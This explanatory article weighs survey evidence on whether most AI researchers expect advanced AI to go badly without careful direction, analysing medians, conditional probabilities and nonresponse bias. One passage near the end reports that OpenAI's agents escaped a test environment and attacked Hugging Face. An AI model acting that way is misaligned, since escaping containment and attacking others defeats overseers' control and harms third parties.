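# Do most AI researchers expect advanced AI to go badly unless it is carefully directed?

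## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Surveys can test much of the claim that most researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) expect advanced AI to go badly unless someone carefully directs its development, because it is a claim about expert opinion. The main source is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she explains in the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, her research group in Berkeley, California.

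The results support a weaker claim. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that the median answer in the December 2024 survey was a 10% chance of disaster. That is a serious risk, but researchers who give that answer do not expect disaster. The survey's main questions about disaster also did not specify whether AI would be carefully directed, so they do not directly measure what researchers expect if it isn't, which is the central part of the claim.

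### Three readings

Someone who tells you that most researchers expect AI to go badly could mean any of these:

- A bad outcome is likelier than a good one (the pessimistic reading).
- A bad outcome is likely enough to matter, even if a good one is likelier (the serious-risk reading).
- A bad outcome is likely if nobody takes special care (the conditional reading).

A researcher can expect advanced AI to go well while believing that it would go badly without careful direction. Similarly, a surgeon may put the risk of a dangerous infection from an operation at 1% and still believe that unsterilised instruments would infect most patients.

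The pessimistic reading is wrong about people who publish AI research. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey that asked respondents to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Most respondents (68%) gave more to good outcomes than to bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists also gave at least 5% to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, so many people reject the pessimistic reading but hold something like the serious-risk one.

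Surveys can't settle how large a chance has to be before it matters, because that is a value judgement. Reports of the results tend to use 5% or 10% as the cut-off. One reader, commenting on an essay by the American writer Richard Hanania, thought that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies, since in either case it makes sense to reduce the risk by a few orders of magnitude. For that reader, a survey median of 2% would already be high enough to matter.

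The conditional reading fits the wording of the claim best. It usually comes with a further belief that careless development is easier, because care takes time and money. The *default outcome* is what would happen if developers followed these ordinary incentives and made no special safety effort. How bad that outcome would be and how likely developers are to drift into it are separate questions, but simple arithmetic shows that, given the survey numbers, a higher estimate of one implies a lower estimate of the other.

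### Advanced AI, bad outcomes and typical answers

Several of the survey's questions concern *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which Grace and colleagues define as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition is about feasibility, so HLMI could exist before any company uses it widely. The question about long-run outcomes is conditional on HLMI existing at some point, but not on how carefully it is built.

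Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns *alignment*, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. The survey describes the difficulty to respondents in the words of the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

The survey has separate questions about the worst outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (*extinction or disempowerment* for short). This includes futures in which people survive but have permanently lost the power to run their own affairs. Grace concedes in the FAQ that nobody knows how respondents divide their probability between literal extinction and the rest, and some respondents' written comments suggest that the share for extinction is low. A headline that reports a 10% answer as "a 10% risk of extinction" therefore overstates what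 respondents answered.

Other studies use different thresholds. A 2026 report from the MIT AI Risk Initiative counts harm as catastrophic if it kills more than a million people or costs over $100 billion, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* A person could consistently think such a catastrophe is fairly likely and extinction is very unlikely. The time period also matters, because a 10% chance in the next ten years means something different from a 10% chance over all time.

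The result also depends on which average is used. The *median* is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size, and the *mean* is their sum divided by their number. Suppose five people give 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 70%. The median is 5%, but the mean is 17.6% because the one very worried person pulls it up. The real answers are similarly skewed. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median of 5%, a mean of 16.2%, and a range of 0% to 70% for the middle nine-tenths of answers, based on 1,321 researchers who answered the general extinction-or-disempowerment question in 2023. Neither average describes researchers' views very well when the answers are this far apart. For a claim about *most* researchers, the median is the better guide, since at least half of them gave that figure or a higher one.

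### How one answer can hide different beliefs about the default

When a researcher answers the extinction-or-disempowerment question, she gives an *overall probability*: the chance of a bad outcome given whatever precautions she expects people to take. The conditional reading needs a *conditional probability*, the chance of a bad outcome if nobody takes special care. If we simplify and suppose that the world either takes care or does not, the law of total probability links the two:

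P(bad) = P(bad | care) × P(care) + P(bad | no care) × P(no care)

The vertical bar means "given that". Each term on the right is the risk in one kind of world, weighted by how likely that world is.

A survey respondent who puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 10% could still put it at 38% if developers and governments don't take care. This would be the case if she thought it 80% likely that they will take care, and put the risk at 3% if they do. The careful scenario would then contribute 0.03 × 0.8 = 0.024 to her total, leaving 0.076 to come from the careless one. Since she gives the careless scenario a probability of 0.2, her risk without care would be 0.076 / 0.2 = 0.38.

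Now keep her 10% overall and her 3% under care, and change only how likely she thinks care is:

| Chance she gives to care | Her risk without care |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 80% | 38% |
| 90% | 73% |

The same survey answer fits someone who thinks the default is only slightly worse than the average case and someone who thinks the default would probably end in disaster. If a respondent put the chance of care being taken above about 93%, the risk without care would have to exceed 100%, which is impossible. The risk with care matters too. A respondent who thought care was useless would put the risk at 10% with or without it.

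The overall figure does limit what the risk without care can be. As long as care reduces the risk, the risk without care is at least the overall figure, and at most that figure divided by the chance of no care. So someone whose overall figure is 10% can think disaster more likely than not without care only if she puts the chance of no care below 20%, which means being fairly confident that people will be careful.

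That is a problem for the strongest form of the claim, which says that the default is probably disastrous and that developers will probably follow it. Anyone who believes both puts each probability above one half, so their overall answer should be above 25%, the product of the two halves. Portfolio reports that 26% of respondents in the 2024 survey gave 25% or more across the three versions of the question. If their answers were coherent, and if "bad" means extinction or disempowerment, then at most about a quarter of respondents could have held the strongest form. Many of the others could still believe the milder conditional reading, that carelessness would be disastrous but people will probably avoid it, though their answers don't show whether they do.

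Another reader of Hanania pointed out that some optimistic forecasts surely allow for governments banning or curbing the technology. The reader thought it would be a mistake to cite those forecasts as a reason not to regulate, since their low estimates of risk may depend on regulation.

Public statements mix the two kinds of probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives both figures in a note. They are not directly comparable, because Williams's figure is conditional and covers a shorter period. He may be more worried than Hubinger, but his overall figure could be much lower than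 70% if he expects governments to act.

There are three main views of how advanced AI is likely to turn out. The first, which is closest to the typical survey answer, is that it will more likely benefit humanity than harm it, but the chance of disaster is too large to ignore. The second is that harm is the default, and that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend this view in a book described in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The third is that ordinary development will be safe enough. On this view, engineers will find and fix AI's faults as they have those of other technologies, and the risk is small even without a special effort.

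*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects individual estimates ranging from below 0.01%, by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yudkowsky's is the second highest, at above 95%. The paper notes that such estimates depend heavily on what each person assumes about how AI will develop, how difficult alignment is and how institutions will respond. Two people's estimates may therefore differ partly because they disagree about P(care) and partly because they disagree about machines.

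### Which researchers

The meaning of "most researchers" also depends on which group is surveyed. The largest surveys sample published AI researchers, meaning people with recent work at leading conferences or journals. In 2023 Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 of them, everyone they could reach from six such venues, and 2,778 replied. These people know how AI systems work. But they are not experts in forecasting, as Grace and colleagues say, and they may know little about the politics and economics that will decide how much care anyone takes. This matters for the formula because P(care) depends mostly on companies and governments.

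Few of them are *safety specialists*, whose job is to reduce the risks of AI. Only 10.3% of respondents told Grace's team that they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and AI Impacts treats that as a rough upper limit on the specialists' share. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the basis of the MIT figures above, samples specialists directly. It used the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts answers over several rounds and can revise its answers between rounds. Of its 272 experts, 99% had at least two years of professional work on AI risk. Specialists have thought longest about the question, but people who find the danger far-fetched have little reason to join the field, so specialists' estimates are likely to be high whether or not the danger is real.

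The staff of *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable models, are a third population and the source of much of the news in September 2026. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, he wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Even taken at face value, this is the serious-risk reading, because he wrote that AI *could* kill us. The surveys also reach frontier staff poorly. The 2024 survey probably under-represents them, because their companies publish less and less at the venues it draws on, and they made up 4% of the MIT panel.

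Interviews only partly fill the gap. The Czech site SMARTmania reports in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* that the nonprofit Palisade Research has published conversations with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It adds that Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative.

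The last group is *superforecasters*, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on other subjects. They are not AI researchers, but they are relevant because their estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are about a tenth of subject experts' estimates, as Kauk notes. Anyone who relies on expert opinion has to explain why these better-tested forecasters disagree with it.

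### What a direct test would need

A direct test of the conditional reading would put the condition into the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll that came close. The organisers of an event at Harvard asked their audience the extinction-or-disempowerment question from the 2023 survey, with the word "unimpeded" added in parentheses. Before the event, the audience's median answer fell between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers. This difference doesn't show how much the added word affected the answers, because the audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, ticked ranges where the researchers typed numbers, and answered after more than two years of further AI progress.

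Grace's team already gives different versions of its question to random subsets of respondents, so differences between the groups' answers beyond chance must come from the wording. Adding a version with a condition about care would isolate the effect of that condition. Better still, the team could ask each person for the risk with care, the risk without it and the chance of care, and then check whether those answers are consistent with the overall answer that person gave.

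The hard part would be defining "no special care." Frontier developers already employ safety teams and test their models before release. A respondent who counts that work as part of ordinary development will assume a fair amount of caution, and will give a lower probability of a bad outcome than a colleague who assumes none. Williams assumed no regulation or coordinated slowdown in his estimate, while the MIT panel assumed no additional safeguards. A researcher could reasonably give a different answer under each condition.

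Indirect evidence is a poor substitute for asking researchers directly. In 2023, 70% of respondents told Grace's team that society should give AI safety research more priority than it does now. Researchers who expect disaster unless AI is carefully directed would give that answer, but so would researchers who think the danger is remote and the research is cheap.

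## What most published AI researchers expect

In the large surveys since 2012, AI researchers have been asked only for the overall probability of a bad outcome, and their answers have been fairly consistent. The typical respondent leans towards expecting a good outcome but gives an outcome like human extinction a 2% to 10% chance, depending on the year and the question.

### Müller and Bostrom's poll

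The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an early poll in 2012 and 2013 and reported it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They wrote to 549 people in four groups, and 170 (31%) replied. Two of the groups had attended conferences, one on the philosophy and theory of AI and the other on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The other two were the members of a Greek association of AI researchers and the 100 most-cited authors in the field.

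Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that machines would one day be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. This is a less demanding standard than the later surveys' HLMI, which has to beat people at every task. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. On average they gave 52% to good outcomes, 17% to a roughly neutral one and 31% to bad ones, including 18% for an "extremely bad" outcome, described in the questionnaire as an existential catastrophe.

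The average hides a large difference between the groups:

| Group | Replies | Good outcomes | Bad outcomes | Extremely bad outcome alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 | 41% | 35% | 18% |
| AGI conference | 72 | 53% | 36% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 61% | 19% | 6% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 | 60% | 21% | 8% |

The two conference groups supplied 115 of the 170 replies, and they gave the worst outcome roughly three times as much probability as the other two groups did. People who travel to a conference on AGI presumably already think it is possible and important. They also gave the best outcome more probability than the most-cited authors did (28% against 20%), so they seem to have expected AI to have larger effects, whether good or bad. The most-cited authors' 8% for the worst outcome is a better guide to the views of AI researchers in general than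 the overall 18%, though it comes from only 29 people.

### Surveys of conference authors from 2016 to 2022

Grace's team put nearly the same question to a much more relevant population in 2016. It wrote to the authors of papers at the previous year's NeurIPS and ICML, the two leading machine-learning conferences. Later surveys have used the same approach, with these results:

| Year of answers | Replies | Response rate | Median chance of the worst outcome |
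|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2019 | 524 | 17% | 2% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |
| 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 10% |

The last column combines answers to two questions. The figures for 2016, 2019 and 2022 are for an "extremely bad" outcome, one of five listed outcomes. The 2024 figure answers the direct question about extinction or disempowerment. In 2023 the median answer to both questions was 5%.

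*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the median answers for 2016 as 20% for an extremely good outcome, 25% for one that is good on balance, 20% for one that is more or less neutral, 10% for one that is bad on balance, and 5% for an extremely bad one, such as human extinction.

Those medians add up to only 80% because each was calculated separately, and the person in the middle for one outcome is rarely in the middle for the next. If three people each put 100% on a different outcome, for example, the median for every outcome would be zero. So the five medians don't describe a typical researcher's beliefs, and adding the two good ones gives only a rough estimate of 45% for the chance of a good outcome.

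The 2016 respondents did not, on the whole, accept the best-known argument for a sudden catastrophe. The argument is that machines that can do AI research would build better machines, which would do better research, and this loop would produce an *intelligence explosion*. Of the respondents who answered a question about this argument, half gave it a 40% chance or less of being broadly correct, and only 29% gave it more than 60%. Many of those who gave an extremely bad outcome a few percent chance must therefore have had another route to such an outcome in mind, or have been allowing for the possibility that they were wrong.

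Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from the same two conferences in 2019. Their median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, the lowest of the series (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). Their question differed slightly from Grace's, which may explain part of the gap. Respondents also tend to pick round numbers, so a median can drop from 5% to 2% without many people changing their minds. Zhang's team reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that most respondents still wanted AI safety to have higher priority.

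By 2022 the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was back at 5%, but answers varied widely. A quarter of respondents put it at zero, while 48% put it at 10% or more. The mean was 14%. That year Grace's team added its direct question about extinction or disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. A second version, which named humans' inability to control AI as the cause, had a median of 10%. Only about 150 people answered each version, so these estimates were fairly rough.

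### Optimists who take disaster seriously

The 2023 survey was much larger, partly because Grace's team expanded it from two publication venues, NeurIPS and ICML, to six. They added a third machine-learning conference (ICLR), two broader AI conferences (AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all the questions stayed the same, so the results can be compared with those of earlier years. However, any change from 2022 could be partly due to the wider range of researchers.

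68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Grace and colleagues call these people net optimists, meaning that the percentages they gave the two good outcomes add up to more than those they gave the two bad ones. The neutral outcome doesn't count.

This is a fairly weak kind of optimism. A researcher who gives 10% to extremely good, 20% to good on balance, 45% to neutral, 15% to bad on balance and 10% to extremely bad would be a net optimist, because her good outcomes total 30% and her bad ones 25%. Yet she would think a good outcome less likely than not, and would put the chance of something like extinction at one in ten. So most respondents don't expect AI to go badly, but we can't conclude from the 68.3% figure that most are confident it will go well.

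Net optimists made up 68.3% of the sample, and 48% of them gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, so about a third of all respondents fit both descriptions (0.683 × 0.48 ≈ 0.33). VentureBeat reports that close to 58% of all respondents considered extremely bad outcomes a "nontrivial possibility", which the survey defined as a chance of at least 5%. These figures imply that more than half of the people who took the worst outcome seriously were optimists on balance (0.33 / 0.58 ≈ 0.57). Dividing AI researchers into optimists and people worried about extinction would therefore put a third of the sample in both groups.

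Similarly, 59% of those who thought bad outcomes more likely still gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. These results support AI Impacts' conclusion that there are few confident optimists or pessimists about advanced AI. Researchers who expect AI to have large effects often seem unsure whether those effects will be good or bad, as did the AGI conference group in Müller and Bostrom's poll.

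### Asking about extinction directly

The five-outcome question is an awkward way to measure extinction risk, because its only explanation of "extremely bad" is one example. The direct question is more specific. In its general form, respondents estimate the probability of "future AI advances causing" extinction or disempowerment, with no time limit.

In 2023 about half of the respondents received this general version, and the rest received one of two variants. One variant asked about extinction or disempowerment within the next 100 years, and the other asked about either outcome caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. AI Impacts says that at least 95% of respondents answered some version of each type of question about extinction, so each version has fewer answers mainly because respondents were divided among the three, not because they skipped the subject.

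| Version in 2023 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| General, no time limit | 5% | 16.2% |
| Within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Through inability to control AI | 10% | 19.4% |

The first two answers are consistent, because anyone who gives 5% to a catastrophe within 100 years should give at least 5% to one at any time. The third is odd, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, and it can't be more probable than all of them combined. Different people answered the two versions, so no one contradicted themselves, but the wording affected the result.

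Across the five-outcome question and these three, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance. Grace and colleagues' range is more useful here than a single figure, because someone could pick a question to support the claim that either "half of AI researchers" or "little more than a third" see a 10% risk.

### The 2024 results

The newest results are in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which was published in September 2026 but surveyed researchers in December 2024. Grace's team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023. 2,052 people replied, and the team analysed 1,580 of their responses after removing people it had invited by mistake.

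The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment was 10%, double the 2023 figure, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 1,489 people answered and the mean was 18.2%. According to Portfolio, 51% of them gave at least 10%.

The gap between the two averages again comes from a few very worried people. Suppose eleven researchers give these percentages:

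0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 10, 15, 25, 50, 80

The median is 10% and the mean is 18.3% (201 / 11). Six of the eleven gave at least 10%, and three gave at least 25%, which is close to the real pattern. The two highest answers account for 130 of the 201 points, nearly two-thirds. A researcher who thinks the risk is negligible can't offset them, because the lowest possible answer is 0%.

Researchers became more worried, but it would be an exaggeration to say they became twice as worried because the median doubled. In the same example, if one of the two people who answered 10% had answered 5% instead, the median would fall from 10% to 5%, while the mean would fall only from 18.3% to 17.8%. Something similar may have happened between the real surveys. The mean for the general question rose by only about two percentage points, from 16.2% to 18.3%. A large minority had already answered 10% or more in 2023,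 so it wouldn't have taken many more such answers to move the median from one popular round number to the next.

VentureBeat quotes the 2023 paper's finding that one in ten participants put at least a 25% chance on outcomes in the range of extinction. In 2024, 26% did, but the earlier figure appears to come from the five-outcome question and the later one from the direct questions. The difference is therefore not good evidence that the share of very worried researchers more than doubled in a year.

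Forecasts of when HLMI would arrive also moved earlier. Respondents' combined forecast gave it an even chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2047 in the 2023 survey, and by 2042 in the 2024 survey. An earlier arrival would leave less time to solve safety problems, which is one plausible reason for higher estimates of risk. But the two rounds sampled different people, and the averages don't show whether those who expect HLMI soonest are also the most worried.

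### The harms that worry researchers most

AI researchers are more concerned about false information than about extinction. In 2024 Grace's team asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Of the respondents, 83% thought that AI making false information, such as deepfakes, easier to spread deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, the highest share for any scenario. Large-scale manipulation of public opinion came next (77%). Between 69% and 72% said the same of dangerous groups gaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and growing inequality.

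Misaligned AI came well below these. Portfolio reports that 46% of respondents worried about a powerful AI whose goals were not set correctly, and 43% about an AI that causes a catastrophe. Nearly half is a large share of a profession, but it looks modest here because respondents worried about almost everything. AI Impacts reports that in the 2023 survey by Grace's team, at least a third of participants thought each of eleven scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern.

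This ranking is compatible with a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. Deepfakes already exist, so respondents can be nearly certain that they will do harm, and respondents didn't have to weigh that harm against a small chance of a far worse outcome when rating their concern. The thirty-year limit may also matter, because someone who expects HLMI in 2070 has little reason to list misaligned AI among her concerns for that period, even if she thinks it will be very dangerous when it comes. But the limit can't fully explain the ranking, because the combined forecast for HLMI falls well within the thirty years.

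The two sets of answers also overlap. The general question about extinction covers any way AI advances might cause it, including a virus engineered with AI's help, which wouldn't require misaligned AI. Some of the researchers who gave 10% may have been thinking mainly about people misusing AI, and they would naturally have ranked dangerous groups above misaligned AI on the list of concerns.

In a different survey, more than 4,000 AI researchers answered an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. Portfolio points out that this doesn't refute the AI Impacts figures, since a person can take an extreme risk seriously while worrying more about other problems from day to day. The 3% figure is still evidence against the idea that AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction.

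### Two polls with other samples

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States in 2024 and published the results in 2025. It drew them from authors and presenters at AI conferences, so they include published AI researchers as well as people from business and policy. Pew found that 56% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults. Of the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, and 15% were more concerned than excited.

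Pew didn't ask for probabilities, and its 56% is a poor match for the 68.3% in Grace's survey because its question had a time limit and covered only the United States. An expert might expect twenty good years for the United States, followed by a global disaster. Pew adds a check from an organisation with no particular interest in existential risk, using a different list of experts. It also found that those who expected harm were a minority, and that the experts were far more hopeful than the public.

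The technology news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. More than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most capable AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). Sandle presents the poll as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. The AI Impacts surveys had already shown this years earlier, with far larger samples.

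With 103 people, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so a result slightly above half could easily come from a population in which most people disagree. "Slowing or stopping" also combines two very different policies, and support for slower development doesn't show how likely a researcher thinks disaster is. A researcher who puts the risk at 3% might think a delay of a few years is a small sacrifice to reduce it, while one who puts it at 30% might oppose a slowdown because she expects less careful developers to take the lead.

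The Cybernews poll still has some value because of its timing. SMARTmania reports that by October 2026, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed a slower pace. Respondents to Grace's latest survey answered more than a year and a half before any of this, and only 34% said they would be most optimistic if AI developed more slowly. Opinion may well have shifted since then, but the two questions were too different, and the newer sample too small, to show by how much.

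### How the two readings fare

In none of the samples did most researchers think a bad outcome more likely than a good one. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, all four groups gave more probability to good outcomes than to bad ones, including the AGI enthusiasts, who gave the most to catastrophe. In the 2023 survey, a clear majority thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. That majority may have shrunk by December 2024, when estimates of the worst outcome were higher. But more than 18% of respondents would have had to stop holding that view for the majority to disappear, and a two-point rise in the mean answer about extinction doesn't suggest so large a change.

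The serious-risk reading is better supported, though how well depends on what probability counts as serious. In 2023 about 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, so most published AI researchers who answered saw a risk of at least that size. At a threshold of 10%, "about half" is more accurate than "most". The share was 51% in the 2024 survey, but with 1,489 answers the margin of error from random sampling alone is about 2.5 percentage points, and in 2023 the share fell below half on most versions of the question. At 25% the reading is false, because only about a quarter of respondents gave a probability that high.

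## Whether the survey answers can be trusted

These shares describe only the researchers who answered, and in 2024 about nine in ten people who received an invitation did not. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the true share who see at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment could be well below the reported 51%. Critics also object to the wording of the questions, the organisers' funding and the idea that people who build AI can forecast its effects. Their objections weaken the exact percentages more than the broader finding that many researchers take the risk seriously.

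### Low response rates

*Nonresponse bias* is the error that arises when those who answer a survey differ from those who don't. Its size depends on why people don't respond. Researchers who are too busy probably hold much the same views as everyone else, but if researchers skip the survey because they find talk of extinction silly, the results will overstate the field's concern.

Grace's team tried to keep people's views on AI risk from affecting whether they took part. AI Impacts says the 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The team offered each person $50 and sent at least four reminders. Extinction first came up on the third page of questions. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything, and 95% of the rest finished. AI Impacts calculates that even if the people who dropped out or skipped the extinction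 questions had been the least worried, the median would still have been 5%.

That argument is weaker for the earlier rounds. Only 73% of the 2022 respondents finished the survey. *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (Grace, 2017) reports that in 2016, a quarter of those who agreed to take it never reached the question about good and bad outcomes.

The invitation was vague, but some recipients could still tell what the survey was about because it named the organisers and linked to their previous surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. In 2024 Grace's team asked people who had declined why they did so. Only twelve replied, and two of them gave reasons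 related to their opinions about AI.

The team also used public data to compare 369 people who answered in 2023 with 589 who didn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Neither gap matters much for the result, because industry and academic researchers had the same median answer on extinction or disempowerment, and women, who expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, make up only about a tenth of the field. Researchers in Asia were also less likely to reply. People who took their first degree there were more worried than others (a median of 10% against 5%), so having too few of them would make the survey understate concern.

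Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, suspects that such surveys attract junior people who don't have much email to answer. She is partly right, because authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. But Grace and colleagues found that 59% of those who did respond gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, almost the same as the 58% for all respondents. The figure was 48% among people who had spent at least twenty years in their field.

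These comparisons can't show whether two people with the same job and the same number of citations differ in opinion. Looking at respondents with little interest in the subject is a more direct check, because they are unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern about it. Those who had given "a little" or "very little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample, while those who had thought about them a lot had a median of 9%.

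Anyone citing the paper on this point should avoid the table in which 71% of the people who had thought most about the subject put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. Another table gives a median of 5% for the same outcome among those who had "thought more". If the two tables describe the same group, as they appear to, one of them must be wrong.

### How far nonresponse could move the result

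In 2024 about 10% of those invited replied, and 51% of those who answered the extinction questions gave a probability of at least 10%. The true share of everyone invited who hold that view could therefore be anywhere from about 5% (0.10 × 0.51), if every non-respondent would have given a lower answer, to about 95%, if they would all have given 10% or more. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about who chose not to reply.

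A more realistic approach is to suppose that researchers who would answer 10% or more are *k* times as likely to reply as the others. If *p* is their true share of the field, their share among respondents is kp / (kp + 1 − p). Setting this equal to 0.51 and solving for *p* gives:

p = 0.51 / (0.51 + 0.49k)

| How likely worried researchers are to reply, relative to others | True share giving at least 10% |
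|---|---|
| Half as likely | 68% |
| Equally likely | 51% |
| 1.6 times as likely | 39% |
| Twice as likely | 34% |
| Three times as likely | 26% |

The widest gap in response rates the team found in 2023 was between industry and academia, with one group roughly 1.6 times as likely to reply as the other. If worried researchers were that much more likely to reply than their colleagues, their true share would be about 39%. Opinion could affect participation more than employment does, but for the true share to be 10%, worried researchers would have to be more than nine times as likely to reply, which is hard to believe because the invitation didn't mention risk. The true share might therefore be a third rather than about half, but nonresponse is unlikely to have made a rare view look common.

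### Changes in wording

Wording visibly affected the answers in both 2022 and 2023. In each year, the median answer was 5% for the general question about extinction or disempowerment and 10% for the version about humans' inability to control AI, even though the second question covers only some of the ways those outcomes could happen.

The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests that this may be a *conjunction fallacy*, the common mistake of judging a detailed story more likely than the general claim that includes it. Mentioning loss of control may make a catastrophe easier to imagine. He also points out that the gap is smaller than it looks, because hardly anyone answers 7%, and he puts the "real" median at about 8%. In 2023, the share giving at least 10% was 47% for the general version and 51% for the version about control. With samples of 1,321 and 661, chance could produce a difference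 this large.

A larger inconsistency has had less attention. In 2023, all respondents divided 100% among the five long-run outcomes, and they gave the extremely bad one an average of 9%. Later in the same survey, they gave extinction or disempowerment averages of 14% to 19%, depending on the version of the question. Most people would count either as extremely bad, so the first figure should be at least as high as the later ones. Some respondents may have expected a catastrophe from AI that falls short of HLMI, which the five-outcome question leaves out. But people probably also give the worst outcome a lower probability when they divide 100% among five outcomes than when they consider it alone.

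Dietterich complained that some questions require respondents to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. This is true of the five-outcome question, but the direct questions about extinction don't require that assumption, and their averages were higher. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who took the survey and later regretted it, objected that the survey didn't specify a mechanism for extinction. That is a fair criticism of the general extinction question, but the answers were no lower when the team specified loss of control, which is still a vague mechanism.

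Framing affects the forecast dates far more than the answers on extinction. According to Portfolio, the 2024 respondents' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of being able to do every *task* by 2042, but every *occupation* only by 2098, although an occupation is made up of tasks. A date from these surveys can therefore mislead unless it is quoted with the question it answers. Rewording the extinction question has moved the median between 5% and 10% and more than doubled the mean, but none of Grace's versions has produced a typical answer close to zero. Grace specified how careful developers will be in none of these versions, so the experiments can't show how much that condition would change the answers.

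### Asking for odds

A different way of answering might change the results much more. In an experiment published in 2023, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked American college graduates about the risk of extinction from AI. They gave some of them examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". Grace and colleagues report that these estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than when people answered in the usual way. A fall of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into one in 20 million.

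AI Impacts replies that a researcher who really thought the risk was one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10%, 50% or more, and it would be strange if they had all meant a tiny number. People who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher answers than others, but their answers should be lower if thinking more about small probabilities brought estimates down.

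These are good reasons to doubt that researchers mistyped their beliefs, but the researchers may not have had precise beliefs in the first place. Someone with a vague sense that the risk is small but real has to turn that feeling into a number. 5% looks small on a scale from 0 to 100, while one in 10,000 might look large next to the odds of being struck by lightning. The lightning example could also pull answers down too far, so the lower numbers aren't necessarily more accurate.

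The results come from members of the public, and AI Impacts knows of only one experiment that found such an effect. The effect may be much weaker among AI researchers, who work with numbers more than most people do. Grace's team could settle this by asking a random half of its next sample for odds. Until someone does that, there is less evidence to answer this objection than any other.

### The organisers' interests

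Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2023 survey. Open Philanthropy supports effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with limited resources and treats AI as a possible threat to humanity's survival. Scientific American reports that these links have made some researchers suspect the movement influenced the questions. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies the movement's campaigns on AI safety, says people in the field are increasingly reluctant to let it set the agenda.

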